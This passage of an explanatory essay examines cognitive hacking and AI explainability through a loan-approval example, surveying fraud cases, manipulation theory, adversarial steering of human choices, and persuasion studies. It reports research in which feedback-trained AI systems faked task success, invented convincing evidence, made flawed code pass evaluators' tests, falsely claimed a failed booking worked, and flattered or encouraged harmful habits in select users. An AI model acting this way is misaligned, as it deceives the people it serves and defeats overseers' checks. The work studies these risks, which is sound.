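# Cognitive hacking and the problem of explainability in AI systems

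## What is cognitive hacking, and what is the explainability problem?

Cognitive hacking means getting a person to believe or decide something by exploiting how people process information rather than by giving them sound reasons. The term comes from computer security, where researchers used it for attacks that target the user instead of the machine. A familiar example is an email to the finance department that appears to come from the chief executive and asks for an urgent transfer. Every computer works properly, and the money is sent because an employee believes the email.

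The explainability problem is that many AI systems produce answers through calculations too large for anyone to follow, including the engineers who built the systems. A hospital or bank that uses such a system has little basis for judging its recommendations.

Cognitive hacking and explainability both matter when an AI system advises someone who then has to decide. Doctors, judges, lenders and military commanders make high-stakes decisions, where errors seriously harm someone's health, liberty, livelihood or life. If they agree with a system because it sounds confident or tells them what they hoped to hear, the decision has no better support than the system's manner. One proposed protection is an explanation requirement, which is a legal, professional or design rule that an AI output must come with an explanation. How much this protects decision-makers depends on what counts as an explanation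 and what counts as a hack, and writers use both words loosely.

### A loan application

When someone applies for a bank loan, for example, they fill in a form, an AI system processes it, and a loan officer approves or declines the loan.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| x | The input | Income, debts, missed payments, years in the job, home address |
| ŷ | The system's recommendation | "Decline" |
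| e | The explanation that comes with it | "Two missed payments in the past year" |
| d | The human's final decision | The officer declines the loan |

The officer is the decision maker, who receives the output and is responsible for the decision. If f is the model, then ŷ = f(x). The officer's decision d depends on ŷ, on e, and on what she knows about the applicant from the file or experience. She rarely finds out whether ŷ was right. An applicant the bank turns down never gets the chance to repay, so the bank's records don't show which refusals were mistaken.

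Suppose first that f is a simple scorecard. It adds 20 points for an income above a set level, subtracts 15 if debt payments take up more than 40 per cent of income, subtracts 10 for each missed payment in the past year, and adds 5 for each full year in the current job. It recommends "approve" for a score of 10 or more. An applicant with a good income, heavy debts, two missed payments and three years in the job scores 20 − 15 − 20 + 15 = 0, so the recommendation is "decline". The officer can do this sum on paper and see that with no missed payments the applicant would have scored 20 and passed. The scorecard is an interpretable model, which means its structure is simple enough for a person to follow the actual calculation and use it as the explanation.

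A model that combines several hundred inputs through millions of learned numerical weights also performs a definite calculation. A computer could print out every step, but no person could follow the printout, so the model is a black box. Secrecy can make even the simple scorecard a black box. If the vendor treats it as a trade secret, the loan officer can't see how it works, even though its author could explain it to her in a minute.

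With a black box, e has to come from something other than reading the calculation. A second program might change the inputs one at a time, record how far ŷ moves, and report which inputs moved it most. If it assigns each input a share of the influence (missed payments 60 per cent, debts 30 per cent, the rest 10 per cent), the result is a feature attribution. A language model might instead write a paragraph of reasons. Both are post hoc explanations, which means that a separate method produces them after the model has given its output, so they can differ from what happened inside the model.

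Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, whether or not it is faithful. If the black box's "decline" depended mostly on the applicant's home address, the explanation "two missed payments in the past year" would be plausible to any loan officer but unfaithful. The explanation "home address" would be faithful, though the officer might find it odd or alarming, and that reaction would be useful to the bank. The officer can judge plausibility by reading e, but to judge faithfulness she would have to compare e with what happened inside the box, which she can't see.

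Explainability is the degree to which people can learn, in terms they understand, why a system gave a particular output. A system whose explanations are easy to understand but wrong only appears explainable.

### From semantic attacks to cognitive hacking

The idea behind cognitive hacking is older than the name. In *The Mesh and the Net* (1994), the American defence analyst Martin Libicki divided attacks on computer networks into physical, syntactic and semantic ones. A physical attack damages electronics and wires. A syntactic attack disables the network's operating logic and makes it crash. A semantic attack leaves the equipment and software running but inserts false statements that the system treats as true. Libicki thought semantic attacks might be the most dangerous and physical attacks the least, the reverse of how casual observers would rank them.

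In one of his examples, software agents would shop for a loan at a thousand banks at once, negotiating with each bank's own program. A dishonest agent could send such a program a thousand different cases and look for patterns, biases and flaws until it had worked out the lending rule. He wrote that software would be better at this than a human fraudster because it shows no emotion and has no fear of punishment.

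A year later, Libicki's *What Is Information Warfare?* defined the semantic attack more sharply, as one in which the system keeps operating and people believe it is operating correctly, but its answers don't match reality. The attack fails if people notice. His example this time was a server that watches financial transactions to learn which institutions deserve trust. A rush of fake business could make a worthless savings bank look sound and draw in real money. In the loan setting, an attack like this corrupts ŷ. Libicki was fairly relaxed about the prospect, partly because he counted on human oversight to catch phony data that a computer would accept.

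The next group of researchers saw the human overseer as the weak point. The Semantic Hacking Project ran at Dartmouth College from 2001 to 2003, according to Thompson and Guillory's *The history of the semantic hacking project and the lessons it teaches* (2025). George Cybenko led it, with Annarita Giani and Paul Thompson, and their first publications on the subject appeared in 2002. Their paper *Cognitive Hacking* defines the term as an attack on a computer or information system that can succeed only by changing users' perceptions and their resulting behaviour. Their *Cognitive Hacking and the Value of Information* contrasts cognitive attacks with autonomous ones, which operate entirely within the computing and network infrastructure. Flooding a website with traffic until it goes down is autonomous, because it works without changing what anyone believes.

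Their standard example involved NEI Webworld, a bankrupt commercial printer in Dallas. In November 1999 it had no assets or operations, and almost nobody traded its shares. According to the US securities regulator, the SEC (1999), three men in their twenties bought large blocks of the stock for pennies a share between 9 and 12 November. On the Friday evening they began posting on internet message boards that a private telecommunications company, LGC Wireless, was about to acquire NEI Webworld. No such talks had taken place. One widely circulated message predicted "a fast mover" with a target price of $5 to $10. Other posts looked like third parties' comments on the news. According to an SEC (1999) press release, the men also used multiple pseudonyms and accounts set up at a university library.

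The stock had closed at $0.13 on Friday. On Monday it opened at $8 and passed $15 within an hour, more than a hundred times Friday's price, before it collapsed. The three sold that day and made about $364,000. Thompson and Guillory put the campaign at more than 500 messages, while the Los Angeles Times (2001) reported false messages on 500 bulletin boards. Two of the men later pleaded guilty and were sentenced to 15 and 10 months in prison, according to the SEC (2001), which also filed a complaint against a fourth participant.

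The message boards delivered the messages and the brokers executed the buyers' orders, without anyone breaking into a system. According to Thompson and Guillory, the exploit worked by giving buyers the impression that many independent people were saying the same thing and that there was no time to lose. They draw the wider lesson from the project that an attacker can succeed by controlling the conclusions users draw, without controlling the system itself.

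The posts also gave a reason why a dead printing company should be worth $8 a share. They said that LGC Wireless was acquiring it, and they included a price target. This explanation was specific and plausible, but false. In the notation of the loan example, the fraudsters supplied both ŷ ("buy") and e ("LGC Wireless is acquiring it"), and e did much to persuade buyers.

The Dartmouth group proposed seven countermeasures that do not rely on asking for reasons. Some are for information from a single source, such as authenticating the source and scoring its past reliability, or modelling how a stream of data should develop and flagging departures from it. Others compare many sources and look for collusion, or for signs in the writing style that one author is behind several names. Thompson and Guillory believe that source ratings, a check on the extraordinary price movement and an analysis of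 style might have exposed the NEI Webworld scheme, but they made that judgement long afterwards and nobody tested it. Nearly all of these methods check a message against something the sender does not control. The countermeasure closest to cross-examination is a questioning game, which the group named after the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. It extracts the truth from a source that gives only a limited number of false answers.

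### Schneier on hacked minds and black boxes

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who teaches at the Harvard Kennedy School, applies the idea of hacking well beyond computers. *The Coming AI Hackers* (Schneier, 2021) defines a hack as a clever, unintended exploitation of a system that subverts its rules or norms at the expense of some other part of the system, and also as something the system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. His favourite example is the tax loophole, which lets an accountant defeat the law's purpose without breaking the law. *A Hacker's Mind* (2023) keeps the same idea, and in an interview about the book Schneier said that a hack "follows the rules but breaks its intent".

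In Schneier's view, people are hackable too, because the brain is a system. It evolved for life in small family groups in the East African highlands, and its cognitive shortcuts suit that life better than life in New York or Delhi. He counts disinformation, personalised advertising and terrorism as cognitive hacks. He also includes talking an employee out of a password, which he calls a hack of trust and authority more than of any computer. He worries about the speed and scale of persuasion by AI systems. AI makes it possible to tailor a story to each of millions of people, whereas a confidence trickster tailors it to one victim and an advertiser broadcasts the same story to everyone. He does not claim that persuasion by an AI system does more damage than persuasion by a person.

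The vocabulary is still in use. In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security*, Schneier (2026) recommends an essay by K. Melton. Melton places most cognitive exploits between perception and conscious thought, in the fast, automatic interpretation that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1.

Schneier's definition of a hack is difficult to apply to the brain itself. A tax code has a text and a purpose, so a clever reader can obey the text while defeating the purpose. The brain has no text and no designer whose intentions a hack could frustrate, and if evolution shaped it for survival and reproduction, it is hard to say in what sense a false belief breaks its rules. The definition fits better when applied to the decision procedure around the person. A bank may require an officer to review every recommendation by reading e and signing, so that somebody catches the bad ones. An output that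 gets her signature by soothing her satisfies the rule but defeats its purpose, which makes it a hack in Schneier's strict sense, with the brain's shortcuts as the means.

Schneier's 2021 essay also describes the explainability problem, which is that even a programmer who reads a modern AI system's code may be unable to find out how the system reached an answer. His medical example is Deep Patient, a system that a research group fed with the health data of about 700,000 people in 2015. It appeared to be good at predicting psychiatric disorders such as schizophrenia, which doctors find nearly impossible to predict before a first episode, but it gave no basis for its predictions. Schneier wrote that a doctor could trust it or ignore it, but could not question it. A doctor can now ask a chatbot for its reasons and receive several fluent paragraphs, but it is harder to tell whether they accurately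 describe how the chatbot reached its answer.

Schneier wants AI systems to explain their decisions, both to make people more comfortable trusting those decisions and to help ensure that nobody has hacked the systems into making biased ones. A plausible explanation reassures people even if it is wrong about how the system reached its decision, but only a faithful explanation can reveal a bias. Schneier also doubts that good explanations will always be available. He sees explanations as a shorthand suited to human decisions, and thinks that forcing an AI system to produce them might make its decisions worse.

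Schneier's essay discusses both cognitive hacking and the explainability problem but does not join them in one full argument. It connects explanations with hacking in two places. The first is about checking for biased decisions, where the AI system is what gets hacked. The second is about AI systems that find loopholes by themselves. Volkswagen's engineers once programmed cars to cheat on emissions tests, and Schneier points out that an AI system might find the same way to hack the test without anyone being able to tell. Neither passage deals with a person who reads an explanation and makes a decision based on it. Schneier does not supply the argument needed to get from "AI systems can hack people" to "AI systems should have to explain themselves".

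### Persuasion, error and overreliance

People often change their minds on an AI system's advice, mostly for reasons unrelated to hacking. For example, a loan officer may be leaning towards approval when the system outputs "decline" with a note that the applicant's debt payments take up 45 per cent of income. She checks the payslips and bank statements, finds the figure correct, and declines. This is honest persuasion because the note gave her a fact relevant to repayment that she could check, and she would not have been persuaded by it if the figure had been wrong.

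Suppose instead that a clerk typed 45 where the form had 15, and the officer, short of time, did not check the statements. She turns away a good applicant because of a plain error, and nothing in the note exploited a weakness in her judgement.

Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, and it can happen without anyone exploiting the user. A bank officer with forty files to clear may have stopped reading the explanations weeks ago and simply confirm whatever the system recommends. The fault lies in her habits and in the bank's staffing. It becomes cognitive hacking if the vendor, whose contract pays for each recommendation that officers accept, notices that they accept more when the text sounds confident and adjusts the tone accordingly. The officer behaves the same way in both cases, but in the second the vendor has chosen the tone to get her to accept more recommendations.

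A hack can also lead to a correct decision. If the confident tone persuades the officer to decline an applicant who would have defaulted, the bank loses nothing. But the same tone would have persuaded her just as easily to make the wrong decision, so an audit that counts only wrong decisions will miss part of the problem.

Philosophers have studied this boundary in their work on manipulation. *Online Manipulation* (2019), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, describes manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly steers someone's decision by targeting a weakness in how that person decides. People know when they are being threatened and can examine an argument they hear, but targets of manipulation do not see what is influencing them. If this account is right, disclosure seems the natural remedy because it makes the influence visible.

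Michael Klenk disagrees in his 2022 paper, *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*. A guilt trip can be obvious to its target and still work. For Klenk, manipulation is careless in that the manipulator wants a certain result and picks a method without caring whether it shows the other person good reasons for it. Disclosure is a weaker remedy on this view, because a loan officer could read a complete description of how the vendor tuned the tone and still respond to that tone.

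*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) examines four dimensions of manipulation: whether the system has an incentive to change people, whether it acts with intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. The paper proposes treating a system as manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. The phrase "as if" lets an investigator study a system's behaviour without first settling whether software can intend anything. The proposed definition does not require harm, which fits the observation that a hack can end in a correct decision.

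### Four cases

Schneier himself uses the evacuation robot as an example. He describes a 2016 study from the Georgia Institute of Technology in which a robot gave participants directions through a building, and they then had to choose whether to follow it in a simulated emergency. All 26 followed, including those who had just seen it navigate badly. When the robot pointed to a dark room with no clear exit, most people obeyed rather than leaving by the door they had entered. Schneier concludes that robots "can naturally hack our trust".

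That goes too far by the definitions above, because the robot's directions were in full view and nobody had tuned them to win unearned trust. The participants relied too much on a robot that gave bad directions. The study does provide evidence of a weakness that somebody could exploit, and that weakness would be serious in a fire. But it was a small experiment with a staged emergency, so we cannot infer from it how an experienced radiologist treats a recommendation about a scan.

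The flattering adviser is harder to classify. A lending assistant might begin each recommendation by praising the loan officer's instincts. The praise has no bearing on whether the applicant will repay, but it isn't hidden, since the officer can read it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum could still call it manipulation if she doesn't notice its effect on her. If she notices and is swayed anyway, their account doesn't cover the case, but Klenk's clearly does. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a primitive program that imitated a therapist. As Schneier retells it, people confided deeply personal secrets to ELIZA even though they knew it was a simple program. This favours Klenk's account, because it shows that people can respond socially to a machine even when they know what it is. For Carroll and colleagues, much would depend on where the praise came from. If the developer trained the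 assistant on how much users liked its answers, the assistant had an incentive to flatter.

In the third case, the system recommends approval and explains that the applicant has a steady job, a good income and nine years at the same address. All of this is true, and the model may have used all of it, but the explanation leaves out two missed payments that counted heavily against approval. This is the purest hack of the four by Schneier's definition, because it follows the rule (give the officer true reasons) but violates its intent. It is also hidden influence, because someone who doesn't know what to look for won't see the omission.

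Every usable explanation leaves things out, so omission alone does not make one a hack. The officer does not want all several hundred inputs, and a summary that drops the ones with little effect helps her. Whether a summary is honest depends on whether information was included because it mattered to the output or because it would help to secure agreement. It is seldom possible to tell which from a single explanation, but comparing a thousand of them might reveal a hack if the omissions always favour the recommendation.

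The home address case from earlier is an example of a fluent false rationale. The model's output depended on where the applicant lives, but the explanation cites missed payments. This explanation could be an error or manipulation. The explanation program may just be inaccurate, and its mistake happened to be easy to believe. That is an error in e, and the officer who accepts it has not been manipulated. Or the developer may have tried several styles of explanation, kept the one that officers accepted most often, and never checked any of them for faithfulness. That conduct fits Klenk's notion of carelessness almost exactly, even if no one deliberately lied.

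### Does a hack need a hacker?

The culprits in the NEI Webworld fraud were named people with a motive and a brokerage account. Cybenko and his colleagues wrote about attacks, a word that suggests an attacker. Schneier sometimes describes harm without an attacker and sometimes stresses the people behind the AI. In *The Coming AI Hackers*, he notes that recommendation engines learned to push people towards extreme content because it kept them watching, and that "it didn't take a bad actor". Yet in the same essay he warns readers never to forget the human hackers who control the AI hackers. Talking about *A Hacker's Mind* two years later, he was more concerned about AI doing what its designers intended than about it doing what they did not.

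Both can be true of different systems, and a definition of cognitive hacking should cover both. The cases suggest that it should require something to have selected the influence because it works on people. That something can be a fraudster at a library computer, a vendor who compares two versions of a text, or a training process that rewards convincing answers. A definition that required a person with bad intentions would leave out the recommendation engine, which exploited its viewers' attention without one. The evacuation robot and the clerk's typing error would both count if misleading a person were enough, and the term would then be too broad to be useful. The EU's AI Act is similar in that its ban on manipulative systems covers techniques that have either the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.

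A drawback of this reading is that whether an output is a cognitive hack depends on how it was produced, which the person receiving it usually cannot see. Two banks could show their loan officers the same recommendation and the same explanation, word for word, and only one of the two texts might be a hack. Telling them apart would require knowing what the developers measured, what they rewarded and which versions they discarded, but the loan officer has only the recommendation ŷ, the explanation e and the applicant's file.

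## How can an AI system come to exploit the people it advises?

An AI system can come to exploit its users in three ways. A person or company may design its outputs to steer users. The system may learn to predict how people choose and use those predictions to steer them. Or developers who train it on human approval may unintentionally teach it to win approval without being right.

### Outputs that someone designs to steer people

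The vendor that adjusts its tone so that loan officers accept more recommendations takes the first route. Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making* quotes a description of the procedure by Christopher Wylie, the Cambridge Analytica whistleblower. The attacker identifies people's cognitive biases, mental shortcuts that tend to cause systematic errors, and then exploits them.

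Some of these shortcuts are social. Schneier describes an experiment in which people rated a computer's performance less harshly when they entered the rating on that same computer, apparently to spare its feelings. In another, a computer gave people obviously fictional "personal" information about itself, and they tended to share real information about themselves in return. A lending assistant could exploit the same habit by saying it found a case difficult before asking the officer to agree with it. Schneier expects developers to build machines that act like people in order to fool their users.

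A designer using a language model can give it a short instruction instead of writing its outputs. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how much the instruction matters. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, and rated their agreement with a political statement before and after. When the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible, opinion moved by 8.34 percentage points compared with a control group. When it was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, opinion moved by 10.60 points, about 27 per cent more. Some instructions based on psychological techniques, such as recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, worked less well than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

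Personal tailoring added little. Giving the model information about the participant, or training it on such information, raised the effect by 0.43 points on average, and no method of tailoring added more than one point. This weakens Schneier's worry about stories tailored to each of millions of people, at least for political opinions. His worry about scale remains, since one instruction can apply to millions of conversations at once.

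### A system that learns how people choose

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a system that finds human weaknesses by itself, so its designer doesn't have to know which ones to exploit. They first trained a neural network on records of people playing a simple game under ordinary conditions, to predict each player's next move from the moves and rewards so far. Then they trained a second program, the adversary, to steer this simulated player towards a chosen behaviour. The adversary could train on the simulation far more often than on people. Finally, they tested it on volunteers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online work.

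In the first game, participants repeatedly chose between a left and a right square. After each choice they saw a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The adversary decided before each turn which squares would pay, and its goal was to make people prefer one of them, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so it couldn't make the target pay more overall. The 157 participants chose the target 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for an equal split.

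In simulated games, the adversary put the target's rewards on turns when the player would probably choose the target, and used up the other square's rewards on turns when the player probably wouldn't choose that one. An early run of rewards established the habit of choosing the target, and occasional rewards were then enough to maintain it. If a player usually returned to the target after trying the other square once and getting nothing, the adversary put the other square's reward on the next turn, when the player would miss it.

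These tactics were specific to how people learn. The adversary trained on human data got Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, to choose the target only 55 per cent of the time. An adversary trained to exploit Q-learning got simulated humans to choose it 58 per cent of the time.

The second game tested self-control. Participants saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common kind (90 per cent of them) and hold back for the rare kind. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it had no information about the individual player. The 139 participants who played against it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary placed more of the rare shapes late in the game, when people were more likely to make mistakes, but spread them out so that players would not become alert.

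The third was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round the participant received 20 units of money and could give some to a partner, the experimenters tripled that amount, and the partner chose how much to return. The adversary played the partner. One version, which aimed to earn as much as possible, repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply after people had begun to trust it, and repaid nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from its 209 participants than a partner that repaid at random. Another version, which aimed to equalise the two players' earnings, produced a smaller gap than both the first version and the random partner, so the method can also be used to make outcomes fairer.

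The adversary in the squares game told the players nothing false. Whenever a player chose a square with a reward assigned to it, the adversary paid that reward, and an auditor who added up the assigned rewards would have found the same total for both squares. The players could not see the manipulation because it lay in the timing of the rewards. A lending system that controlled the order of the files, or which accurate facts appeared first, could use similar means.

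But these were games for pennies, and the adversary controlled all the feedback players received. In *AI Is Learning to Manipulate Us, and We Don't Know Exactly How* (Hurt, 2021), Dezfouli calls the implications "potentially quite staggering". The experiments support the narrower conclusion that, in tasks simple enough to simulate, a program can find and use patterns in human choice that nobody pointed out to it.

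Hackenburg and colleagues used a related method in their 2025 study of conversation, which is much harder to simulate than a choice between two squares. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's belief would change. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the prediction model picked the one with the largest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of two openly available Llama models. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model.

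Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, possibly because their drafts were too similar for choosing among them to make much difference. Still, the results suggest that a persuader with a modest budget could use this method. A lending vendor may already have suitable data if it keeps the wording of past recommendations and records which ones officers accepted.

### Training that rewards approval

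In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by asking people to choose the better of two short video clips of the robots' behaviour. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The robot learned this without anyone programming it to deceive, because the training reinforced whatever people approved of and a fake grasp could pass for a real one from that camera angle.

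Developers of language models use a similar method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate answers, and a reward model learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. The language model's reward therefore depends on how good its answers look to the raters.

An invented example shows how much that can matter. Suppose that raters approve 80 per cent of correct answers, whether or not they are polished with confident wording and convincing detail. They approve 30 per cent of unpolished wrong answers and 70 per cent of polished wrong answers.

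| Model | Approval from correct answers | Approval from wrong answers | Total approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% accurate, plain | 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48 | 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12 | 60% |
| 60% accurate, polished | 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48 | 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28 | 76% |
| 80% accurate, plain | 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 | 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 | 70% |

Polish raises approval by 16 points without making any more answers correct, while a large improvement in accuracy raises it by 10. A plain model would need to be 92 per cent accurate to match the polished model's approval. Polish also raises the share of approved answers that are wrong from 20 per cent (12 of 60) to 37 per cent (28 of 76), and it weakens the incentive to improve accuracy afterwards. If the polished model becomes 80 per cent accurate, its approval rises only from 76 to 78 per cent, because raters already approve most of its mistakes.

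Polish gains more approval than the improvement in accuracy only if raters approve more than 55 per cent of polished wrong answers. If they checked carefully enough to approve only 30 per cent, the advantage would disappear.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how real evaluators respond. In one task, a small language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people with experience of this kind of reading, gave them the passage and three minutes to judge the answer, and paid them twice as much for a correct judgement as for a wrong one. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators did not know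 whether the model had produced an output before or after the feedback training.

After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 points, depending on the task and the reward, but accuracy barely changed. The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task, one built from judgements of similar arguments and one from general chatbot preferences. They also looked at questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

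| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators misjudged 58.5 per cent of the outputs they saw, which is worse than random guessing. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because they used their full three minutes both before and after the training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs.

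The outputs had changed in ways that made mistakes harder to catch. In the reading task, the model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and stopped contradicting itself when it defended a wrong answer. Its programs became harder to read, and incorrect ones now passed the few tests that evaluators wrote. The programming reward partly explains this, since the researchers designed it to imitate evaluators who ran only a few simple tests. When they rewarded actual correctness instead, the model misled people far less often and its accuracy improved, which is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem.

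This was a study of small models on two tasks, and current systems are far more capable. Greater capability could lead to fewer wrong answers, but it could also make the remaining ones harder to spot.

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they already believe or want to hear, is a milder form of the same problem. If an officer writes that an application looks fine to her, a sycophantic assistant finds reasons to agree. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that earlier research had found sycophancy in language models, but that nobody knew how much came from feedback training and how much from the text the models first learned from.

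In their own experiments, a model trained on the reactions of its users instead of those of paid raters. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In one setting, a user asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. Admitting the error tended to earn bad feedback, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a harmful habit, such as drug use, that they wanted to continue, and the assistant learned to encourage them.

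The researchers then changed the simulation so that only 2 per cent of users in the drug-use conversations rewarded such encouragement. The assistant learned to identify these users from cues in their background and encourage their habits, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not change. If a lending assistant trained on officers' ratings behaved like this, an audit of its average conduct could miss that it gave a few officers nothing but flattery.

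Attempts to correct the behaviour worked only partly. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the assistant's encouragement of harmful habits, even at 75 per cent of the training data. The researchers also had another model screen out harmful conversations before training. This stopped the false claims about bookings, but the assistant began to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The study shows that a model can learn to single out users whose feedback rewards such behaviour, if such users exist. Since no real people took part, it does not show how often feedback from actual customers would teach a model to do any of this.

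More recent evidence from a commercial product is suggestive but less clear about the cause. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which they believed were equal in scale but differed in later training. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate factual claims was 12.5 points lower. One would expect this pattern if training rewarded polish, but OpenAI's methods are not public, so other changes could have produced it.

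### How persuasive are current systems?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with skilled human persuaders. In the experiments on opinions, participants discussed one of ten UK policy questions by text, usually for about 14 minutes, and did not learn whether their partner was a person or an AI system. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. These debaters chose the policy questions and had about eight hours of paid research time. Most later returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

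| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems' lead over the coached debaters seems to come from how much they write. They replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI systems to the debaters' length and pace, the lead disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims also changed more minds.

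Another experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

It is hard to say whether this is cognitive hacking, because giving people relevant facts normally gives them sound reasons. But the participants were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the participant's sense that the persuader had made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

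The researchers offer several explanations for the effect of volume. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to contain an argument that appeals to a particular listener. People might also treat the number of arguments as a sign that a case is strong. Only this last explanation clearly involves exploiting a mental shortcut, and the researchers could not tell from the experiments which explanation was right.

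The 2025 study found a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. Its fact-checking process rated 81 per cent of all the models' claims as accurate, but the instruction to use facts and evidence cut the accuracy of the newer GPT-4o's claims from 78 to 62 per cent. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent.

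The falsehoods may not have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to use fabricated information, its claims became less accurate but it did not become significantly more persuasive. The inaccuracy looks more like a side effect of producing so many claims, so a trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness may be avoidable. Training the Llama models to imitate successful conversations made their claims more accurate and neither reduced nor increased their persuasiveness.

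### From political opinions to professional decisions

A loan officer has protections that participants in these political studies lacked: training, a file to check, and a question that is partly about facts. Knowledge helped somewhat in the 2026 experiments. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The format of the advice may also protect her. In the 2025 study, a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, so a short note beside a recommendation probably has less influence than a chatbot that answers every objection. The £1 donation was a small decision, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the results may differ when more is at stake.

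Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and a new round of donations showed no detectable effect. That decay is a serious limitation for a political campaign, but it matters much less for a loan, because the officer only has to remain persuaded until she signs. She also uses the same system every day, and the experiments did not establish whether repeated conversations would strengthen its influence.

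Wen's evaluators had a task that resembles professional work more than a chat about politics does. They had to judge whether an output was correct. They had the source or a way to test the output, a short deadline and a financial incentive to be right. After the feedback training, they still approved about half to two-thirds of the wrong outputs. A doctor with a few minutes to check an AI system's summary against a patient's chart faces a similar task, although she has more expertise and is responsible for the outcome.

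None of these experiments observed doctors, judges, lenders or commanders deciding real cases, so they don't show how often such people would accept wrong advice. But they give a hospital or bank reason to be wary of a system trained on the approval of hurried reviewers. If people accept its advice more often after an update, the advice may have improved, or its mistakes may have become harder to see. The institution can find out which only by checking a sample of the outputs against the correct answers, with more time than the reviewers had.

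## Why would requiring explanations protect a decision maker?

Checking a sample of old recommendations can show a bank that something is wrong with its lending system, but it takes time and doesn't help the loan officer with the file on her desk. If each recommendation had to come with reasons, she could judge whether they were good before she signed.

In his 2021 essay, Schneier wants explanations partly so that people can check that AI systems "haven't been hacked to make biased decisions". The hack in that passage targets the system, for example by tampering with a lending model. Cognitive hacking targets the officer, and showing that explanations would protect her takes a longer argument. Schneier doesn't spell that argument out, so the version below is a reconstruction.

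1. A person who sees only an output cannot tell a well-founded output from one that exploits her.
2. An explanation shows the grounds on which the system produced the output.
3. A person who sees bad grounds will notice that they are bad.
4. No person or training process has shaped the explanation to win agreement.

If all four premises are true, requiring explanations reduces cognitive hacking.

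In the home address example, the recommendation "decline" looks like any other without an explanation. An explanation that named the address as the main reason would alarm the officer, and she would go through the file herself. But she would sign if the explanation cited two missed payments instead, if she were too busy to react to the word "address", or if the vendor had tried ten descriptions of the same reason and kept "local economic conditions" because officers objected to it least.

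Premise 1 depends on what the officer can check, so examples can test it. The other three premises depend on how explanations and readers behave in practice, so settling them requires experiments.

### What a person can check without an explanation

Suppose that the lending assistant calculates the monthly repayment on a loan of £10,000 over three years, at an interest rate of 0.5 per cent a month. The officer can do the same sum with a calculator:

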